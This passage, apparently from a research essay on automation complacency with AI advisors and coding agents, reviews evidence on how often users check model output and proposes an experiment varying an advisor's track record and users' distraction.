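In the 1993 experiments, people missed many failures only when they had other tasks to do. Someone who asks an AI advisor a question and reads the answer may have no such distraction. If she misses an error, it may be because she doesn't know enough to recognise it, and then the advisor's record would hardly matter. The emissions experiment fits this account, because the type of error mattered far more than the advisor's early record.

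Many users also report being wary. People in the interview study said they assumed output was wrong until they had checked it. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of students who used these models for an assignment reported checking the output in at least one way. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users checked AI output and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. The students had grades at stake and could often test their code. Their most common method, "manual reasoning", might also mean little more than reading the answer and thinking about it.

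People don't always attend to information that is in front of them. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that was waiting for their decision, and some process-control students opened the right readings without taking them in. So the analogy can't depend entirely on whether people are busy with another task.

Automation complacency is probably strongest for AI agents that work in the background and weakest for single questions whose answers the user reads carefully. Background work may be growing. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

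### An experiment to test it

A researcher could vary the advisor's record and the user's other work separately. Each participant would review 200 answers with links to their sources. Only the last answer would be wrong, and anyone who opened its link could see that the source contradicted it. The researcher would also spread 40 practice answers among these and give feedback on each. Two of the practice answers would be wrong for half the participants, and none would be wrong for the rest. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* similarly changes how often rare cases appear in the feedback without changing the real work.

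Half of each group would have a second task, such as answering messages. The researcher would log which sources people opened, much as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged links and searches. The log would separate people who never opened the sources from people who opened them but missed the contradiction.

If the analogy holds, people whose practice answers were all correct should open fewer sources and miss the final error more often, especially when they have a second task. If it fails because people already give their full attention to reading an answer, the accuracy of the practice answers should make no difference to people without a second task. Giving some participants a final error that only a specialist could recognise would also show how many misses come from lack of knowledge.

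Comparing people with and without a second task would take roughly 750 people if the practice record changed the detection rate by 20 percentage points more in one group than in the other. That is about four times as many as a test of the record alone would need. Testing the specialist error would require even more people.
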